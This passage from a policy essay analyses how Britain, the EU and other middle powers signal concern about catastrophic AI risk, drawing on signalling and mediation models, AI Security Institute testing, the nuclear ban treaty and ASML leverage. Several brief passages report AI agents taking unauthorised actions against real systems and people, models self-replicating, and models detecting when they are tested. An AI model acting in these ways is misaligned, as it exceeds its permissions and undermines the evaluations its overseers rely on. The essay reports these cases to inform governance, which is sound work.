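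The lack of a law is therefore weaker evidence that the British government is unconcerned than it would be for a government with little to lose. In the earlier example, which involved a government with little to lose, the lack of a law lowered a rival's belief that the government was concerned from 0.5 to 0.33. Suppose fear of losing Google DeepMind and American investment meant that a concerned British government would regulate with probability 0.4 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.2. The rival's belief would then fall only to 0.43.

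### Paris and the Institute's new name

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, citing concerns about national security and global governance, Startups Magazine reports. The British government complained that the text was vague about governance and avoided the harder questions about security, so it may have wanted a stronger declaration. Vice President Vance attacked regulation at the summit, so the two governments could have refused for nearly opposite reasons.

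Foreign officials could also suspect that Britain simply didn't want to oppose Washington. Britain's explanation would have been more convincing if the government had proposed tougher wording or gone ahead with its own bill.

Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called this a logical next step that would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took it as a hint that Britain would follow the United States toward lighter regulation. The Institute dropped its work on bias and free speech to focus on security and crime, although Kyle insisted that its work would not change.

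The new name is poor evidence that Britain had lost interest in catastrophic risk, though it probably pleased American officials. Bias and free speech are serious subjects, but they have little to do with that risk. Eight months later, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a minister still listed chemical and biological risks and autonomous systems as part of the Institute's work. If anything, the Institute had narrowed its work to the risks that matter most for this kind of signal.

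### Public money spent on foreign models

The Institute is the most substantial thing the UK has done about frontier AI. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its technical staff alone is almost three times as large as the entire staff of the EU's enforcement unit was in August 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the Institute in October.

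By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, nearly all of them foreign or foreign-owned. In 2026 it compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

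The Institute can test any model it can download without the developer's permission, but it needs the company's consent to test closed models. Developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly reported that MPs were worried by claims that the Institute could not access some models. Access has since improved, and the Institute now reports that it tests leading models before release and has privileged knowledge of how companies develop them.

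The Institute still can't insist on any of this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor reports of incidents. A company can also release a model that the Institute considers dangerous. In July 2026, a research group called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*.

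Narayan has presented the Institute's testing as evidence of Britain's sincerity. Computer Weekly quoted Narayan as saying that one of its reports showed "how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI". The Institute's budget is a real expense, but it is only about £1 a year per person. A government unconcerned about AI safety might pay that for better cyber defences and good relations with AI companies. The parliamentary committee also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI testing services, which would give the government a commercial motive.

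The Institute's research topics are better evidence of the government's view of AI risk than the Institute's budget is. It tests whether models can copy themselves, conduct AI research on their own and escape human control. A government that didn't believe in these dangers would have little reason to pay for such tests, though it would still want to know how well models can hack.

Support from AI companies makes Britain's signal harder to interpret. The October plan includes £100 million of public money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, and Google DeepMind will be a partner. This support helps Britain prepare for a catastrophe at lower cost, but it also gives ministers a reason to avoid offending the companies. Foreign officials would learn more if the Institute risked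 its future access by publishing a damning test result that a developer wanted to suppress than if its budget increased again.

### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has made AI safety much more prominent in British diplomacy. In September he told the United Nations that Britain wanted to help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham was willing to disagree with Washington in public, which the government had avoided doing in Paris.

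Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records his central demand, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. His warning came from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which the government published the same day. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, posted a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In the passages that Burnham read aloud, the Institute said that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". The Institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The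 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
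- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Observers could reasonably infer that Burnham was repeating what the government's own experts believed. Publishing their letter made it harder for the government to claim later that nobody had warned it. But there were other reasons to speak that day. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. The coming presidency also gave Britain a chance to lead on a subject that interests every large power.

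### Principles first or a law first?

Two parliamentary committees have called for legal requirements on AI, not just principles. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with the power to enforce it. The committee focused on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so a bill written for those purposes might contain little about catastrophe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report is more relevant to frontier AI. It recommends a legal duty to prevent harm and lists the lack of any power to halt a dangerous model among ten gaps in British law.

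The government has no timetable for an AI bill, but Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". When MPs asked about a bill on 30 November, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree the Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to start applying safeguards sooner.

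A good argument for this order is that Google could move research to a country with weaker rules if Britain regulated alone. Common rules would give it less reason to leave. But Britain is asking other countries to accept duties that it hasn't imposed on Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Parliament could require incident reports and independent checks from the company without waiting for the G20.

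The steps Britain has taken differ in what it would lose by reversing them.

| Step | Kind of signal | What the government loses if it reverses course |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Cheap talk, apart from the expense of the summit | Some credibility as a host |
| Promise of an AI bill, 2024 | Weakly tied hands | Criticism from MPs, but so far no obvious penalty from voters |
| Refusal to sign in Paris, 2025 | Cheap talk | Almost nothing, since it could support a later declaration |
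| Renaming the Institute, 2025 | Cheap talk | Almost nothing |
| Funding the Institute | Sunk cost, renewed each year | Expert staff and the companies' trust, which would take years to rebuild |
| Call for human control, November 2026 | Mostly cheap talk | Embarrassment during the G20 presidency |
| Manchester Compact, if G20 members agree it | Weakly tied hands | Reputation, since G20 declarations carry no legal penalties |

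### What a binding law would add

A law would let the Institute or a new regulator demand access that companies can now refuse. It would also test, more directly than any other step ministers have taken, whether they are willing to risk losing some of Google's research and angering Washington.

Foreign officials would learn more if Britain passed the law before the Compact, when doing so would be riskier. If Britain waited until the United States and China had agreed to similar rules, Google would have little reason to move and Washington little reason to object, so even an unconcerned British government might pass it.

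A British law would be a fairly weak commitment, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal one within a year. To repeal a law, the EU needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, although it amended the AI Act in months. Britain could bind itself more firmly by putting the same duties in a treaty.

The law would also have to cover what developers do before they sell a model. If it applied only to models on sale in Britain, foreign developers could withdraw from a fairly small market, and the law would miss the danger Burnham described to MPs. An AI system that helps build its successor does so inside the laboratory, perhaps months before either is on sale. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models. Google DeepMind would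 bear much of that burden, so these controls would put at risk the part of the AI industry that Britain can least easily replace.

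## Can states outside the AI race build trust between those inside it?

The most dangerous doubts about sincerity are between the United States and China, which lead the race. If China misjudges how much the United States fears an AI catastrophe, it may race when it could have held back. If Britain made the same mistake about France, little would change.

Evidence that European governments are concerned does little to remove that doubt. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that the American government is concerned. They also think the chance that European governments are concerned is 80% if the American government is and 70% if it isn't, since officials on both sides of the Atlantic read much of the same research. Proof of European concern would then raise their estimate for the American government only from 50% to 53%. American officials would probably learn even less about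 the Chinese government, which has less in common with European governments.

States outside the race could do more as mediators, by telling each side what they know about the other. They could also publish evidence that both sides can use, or make it harder for one side to gain an advantage when the other holds back.

### When do rivals believe a mediator?

Kydd (2006) asked in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* how a third party could help two states that might cooperate but don't trust each other. The mediator in Kydd's model has some information about whether each state is trustworthy and passes it privately to the other. Kydd assumes that the mediator tells the truth only when that serves its interests, and that both states know this. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), an earlier version, works through the reasoning.

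Suppose Beijing will restrain its developers only if a mediator vouches for Washington. The chance that Washington would hold back too is 0.8 if the mediator has good news about Washington and 0.2 if it has bad news. The mediator gains 1 if both countries hold back and 0 if both keep racing. Whether it reports honestly depends on how much it values the remaining outcome, in which Beijing holds back and Washington pulls ahead.

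| Value to the mediator if Washington pulls ahead | Expected gain from vouching after good news | Expected gain from vouching after bad news | What the mediator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Always vouches |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Always vouches |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | Vouches only after good news |
| −5 | −0.2 | −3.8 | Never vouches |

Beijing can learn something only from the mediator in the third row. The mediator in the second row only wants cooperation and doesn't mind if Washington cheats Beijing. It vouches for Washington even after bad news, because vouching still has a one-in-five chance of producing cooperation. Beijing knows this and ignores the advice. The mediator in the last row is so afraid of making a mistake that it gives the same warning whatever it learns.

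Kydd calls the useful kind of mediator "exploitation averse", meaning one who would rather see no cooperation than see one side exploit the other. In a war, a mediator may feel this way because they want a compromise. Breaking a peace deal improves a side's chance of total victory, so such a mediator has reason to warn the other side. But a mediator who finds war unbearable will say whatever might stop the fighting. When George Mitchell, a former US senator, mediated in Northern Ireland, he assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. Kydd points out that the assurance would have made Mitchell less believable if they had taken it literally.

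### Would a frightened regulator be honest?

A government that cared only about preventing an AI catastrophe would probably belong in one of the first two rows. Two countries racing may be more dangerous than one, since each skimps on safety to keep up with the other. If so, this government would want either of them to stop, even if the other took advantage. It would then have reason to tell Beijing that Washington was sincere, whether or not it believed so. Its fear of a catastrophe would therefore make its assurances about other countries unreliable, even though the same fear makes its own laws convincing.

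European governments may also fear a world in which one country controls the most powerful AI, and that fear could make them more honest. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that Washington's June 2026 cut-off came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. After that experience, Europeans have a selfish reason not to help the United States trick China into falling behind.

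Most of them would still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. In Kydd's one-round model, a mediator with that bias can be honest with Washington about Beijing, because it doesn't want China to exploit the United States, but it can't be honest with Beijing about Washington.

Two mediators with opposite biases might build trust where one couldn't. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that Brazil, Russia and 27 other countries signed up in 2026 to an organisation China had proposed. Brazil could perhaps advise Beijing about Washington while Britain advised Washington about Beijing. But each would need to know about the other side's developers, and Britain's testing institute knows far more about American laboratories than about Chinese ones.

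A mediator with a limited bias may still be honest to protect its reputation. Suppose nobody would consult a mediator again after it vouched for a country that then cheated. In the example, the mediator that only wants cooperation gains 0.2 by vouching after bad news, but has a 0.8 chance of losing its position. It will be honest if it values the position at more than 0.25. The mediator in the first row gains 0.6 with the same risk, so it will be honest only if it values the position at more than 0.75.

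Kydd notes that President Clinton had little reason to worry about future work as a mediator when he hosted Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David in 2000. A testing agency that publishes results every few months has more to lose from a false report. But its record on small questions might not persuade Beijing to rely on it for a decision that could make China lose the race.

Bias can even help a mediator deliver a different message, that one side should make a concession because the other will fight without it. Kydd (2003) argues that a mediator friendly to the side being advised is more convincing, because it wouldn't recommend a concession it thought unnecessary. Britain might therefore persuade Washington that Beijing would never limit training without relief from chip export controls, even if it couldn't persuade Beijing that Washington was sincere.

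Third parties might also help without reporting anything. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* (2012) analyses businesses that make expensive preparations because two leaders have promised to cooperate. A leader who plans to cheat may not want to mislead those businesses, so the promise becomes more believable. If American data centre owners began installing monitoring equipment for a deal with China, a president who intended to break the deal would be wasting their money. That president would care much less about European companies' losses.

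### What facts could outsiders supply?

A mediator's motives matter less when both sides can check its claims, as they sometimes can with published test results and incident reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions 19 events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. Britain's testing institute recorded these events across ten evaluation runs.

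Reports like this can't prove that American officials are concerned about the danger, but they can make it hard for those officials to be unaware of it. Suppose Beijing thinks the officials would be concerned with probability 0.7 if they knew that agents were escaping their tests, and 0.3 if they didn't. If Beijing thinks they are equally likely to know or not, it puts the overall probability that they are concerned at 0.5. A public report prominent enough to convince Beijing that they know would raise that to 0.7.

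Outside testers could also check whether the two countries kept a promise, such as not releasing models that can help make a biological weapon. Both countries would have to accept the test in advance, because experts can disagree about the same model. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*). Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed the threshold for self-replication.

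Measurement is also falling behind the models. The research organisation METR estimates how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026 its estimate for an early version of Mythos was about 17 hours, but it warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a tester might miss dangerous behaviour.

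A careful report can also make the race worse. If Britain announced that an American model was exceptionally good at hacking, Chinese officials might conclude that they needed one like it.

Few outsiders can force a developer to provide such evidence. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without frontier developers, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found were in binding law, and outside the EU none required a developer to evaluate its model. Almost every testing body they found lacked the power to act on its results.

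### Secrets, alliances and closed laboratories

Even the AI Office can't simply pass on what it learns. It has to protect developers' secrets, and Washington would strongly resist sending details of American safeguards to Beijing. A summary without the sensitive parts may not contain enough for a suspicious rival to check. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that serious global coordination won't be possible while private companies hold the data on what their models can do. The think tank expects coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

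A state's alliances can also make its test results harder to trust. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates export controls and supplies for the chip industry. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* reports that the European Commission and Germany also joined and that the founding declaration isn't binding. Chinese officials would have reason to wonder which test results these members had withheld, even if the published ones were accurate.

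European officials also have too little access to China's AI laboratories. They can download Chinese open models, but so can the Americans, who don't need Europe to test them. American officials would most like to know what Chinese laboratories have not released, and neither the EU nor Britain has a right to inspect those laboratories. China is in a similar position. Bello notes a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that companies may first automate AI research internally, where outsiders can't see it, and the AI Office may have no authority over that work.

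### The nuclear ban treaty

States with no nuclear weapons have already tried to restrain those that have them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its members may not develop or possess nuclear weapons, threaten to use them, or let another country station them on their territory. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did nearly all their allies. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and cast the only vote against it.

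The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) took effect in January 2021. In *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, Perera (2026) counts 101 supporting states, probably including some that have signed but not ratified the treaty. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

Most members of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so joining required almost no further sacrifice. Sweden had more to lose. It voted for the ban in 2017 but announced in 2019 that it would not sign, after reports that American officials had warned of damage to military cooperation. Signing would have shown that Sweden was willing to make a sacrifice, even though it had no nuclear weapons to give up, but Washington and Moscow would have learned very little about each other from it.

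Supporters argue that the treaty makes nuclear weapons less acceptable. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats. That November, the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members may have influenced that wording, but Russia's threats during its invasion of Ukraine were a more immediate reason for it.

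Members of the nuclear ban treaty attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they postponed a trust fund to pay for it.

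Sceptics can cite the same declaration, in which the members expressed alarm that governments were relying more on deterrence and modernising their arsenals. Inter Press Service reported that the nuclear-armed states seldom acknowledged the ban at the NPT's 2026 review conference. The last draft text still referred to it, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but the conference failed to agree on a text. The ban treaty seems to have changed how some governments talk about nuclear weapons without changing what the nuclear powers do with them.

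The treaty could still be useful if a nuclear power decided to disarm. Under the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), such a state would have 60 days after joining to submit a plan for verifiably eliminating its weapons programme. States outside the AI race could similarly agree in advance how the United States or China would prove that it was keeping an AI treaty. This would save time in a crisis, but it wouldn't give either country a reason to join.

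The EU has one advantage over supporters of the nuclear weapons ban because it can close a market that American developers value. Austria and Ireland had nothing to withhold that the nuclear powers needed for their weapons.

### Plans for joint action

Several recent proposals would have middle powers act together on AI. The term usually means countries with considerable economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. The easiest proposal to support is the Finland-Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Bello reports that signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed it, including the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. The call proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Supporting it involves little sacrifice, so support is weak evidence of concern. The institution would be more valuable if it could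 observe work inside the laboratories, since otherwise it might not know when a threshold had been crossed.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises a much more demanding treaty. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

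The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and Britain produce roughly a fifth of the world's output but have about 6% of its people. Adding Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would bring the population share to about 9%, so the treaty would probably need India or several other large developing countries.

This threshold protects early members from facing a superpower alone, but it also makes their signatures less informative. An unconcerned government could sign for the publicity if it expected the treaty never to take effect. Observers would learn more from governments that stayed in as the total approached 20%. The threat of force is harder to believe, since few middle powers would attack a nuclear-armed state. A country that took the threat seriously might also hide its research.

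*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different plan, led by superpowers. The United States and China would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which proposed the agreement, argues that it could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. Middle powers control some of this supply chain, but Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and relies on American military support.

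The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle powers pool computing power, researchers and data to build competitive frontier models. If they succeeded, they would have capability to give up, and their safety rules would set them back in the race. But Washington and Beijing would face another competitor, with its own reasons to persuade them to slow down.

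### Can the Netherlands use ASML as leverage?

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that influence over supply-chain "chokepoints" like this would help middle powers in almost any AI future.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested that idea by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their 2022–2024 negotiations over exports to China. The United States wanted the Dutch to restrict sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are less advanced than EUV ones. Washington could have imposed the restrictions itself earlier, under a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. The American officials gave several reasons for waiting, mainly the value of their alliances, but none of these officials mentioned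 fear of Dutch retaliation.

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power real leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace it, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and can't force the middle power to give way by escalating. The Netherlands meets the first condition for now. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* cites a report that China had developed an EUV prototype by December 2025, though not yet a commercially viable one.

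The other two conditions are harder for the Dutch. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that an ASML division in San Diego builds the machines' light source, and that less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. About 27%, or almost €9 billion, came from China, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. China could also retaliate. When the Dutch government took control of the chip company Nexperia in 2025, China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda closed factories in Mexico. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, warns that China now knows it can disrupt European industries without much harm to itself.

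The interviews have limits as evidence. They show that the Netherlands had little power to resist an American demand, but the Dutch never tried to stop EUV sales with the support of other governments. In theory, such a group could reduce the amount of trust that Washington and Beijing need. In Kydd's model, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each state. Suppose a state loses *x* if it cooperates and its rival doesn't, and would gain *y* by exploiting a cooperative rival. If *t* is the chance that its rival will cooperate, cooperating is worth *t* − (1 − *t*)*x* and defecting is worth *ty*. The state should cooperate when

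*t* > *x* / (1 + *x* − *y*).

If *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.5, the state has to think there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will cooperate. If outsiders promised to cut off any country that cheated, and this reduced *x* to 0.25, a one-in-three chance would be enough.

ASML's machines are poorly suited to that promise. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a cheater might win the race before it felt the shortage. The Dutch have also kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so an EUV cut-off would mainly threaten the United States. The Dutch could threaten to cut off China's supply of DUV machines and servicing, but Beijing would have to believe they would be equally willing to punish their most powerful ally.

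### How joint action changes the cost

Governments that acted together would share the retaliation. Suppose each government in the invented model loses 0.2 from the race, as before, and a superpower would impose total losses of 10 on any group that restricted its supplies, divided equally among the members.

| Governments in the group | Cost to each | Concerned government (benefit 7) | Unconcerned government (benefit 1) |
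|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | Does not join | Does not join |
| 5 | 2.2 | Joins | Does not join |
| 20 | 0.7 | Joins | Joins |

A small group would send the clearest signal of concern. The Netherlands acting alone would risk more than even a concerned government could accept, while an unconcerned government could join a group of 20 for appearances. But the larger group would have a better chance of changing what the superpowers do, so a government that cared about preventing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

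Losses would be unequal. A restriction on ASML would hit the Netherlands much harder than Greece, so Dutch participation would be more informative than Greek participation. If other members compensated the Dutch, they would take on the burden, and their willingness to pay would become part of the evidence.

A cut-off would also leave the motive unclear. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy suggest that middle powers use chokepoints to secure continued access to American models, a sensible goal that has little to do with catastrophe. If European governments offered to lift a restriction in return for access to Mythos, they would show Washington that they wanted the model. Their fear of a catastrophe would be easier to believe if they offered to lift it only in return for inspections of both American and Chinese laboratories, which could also give each superpower evidence about the other.
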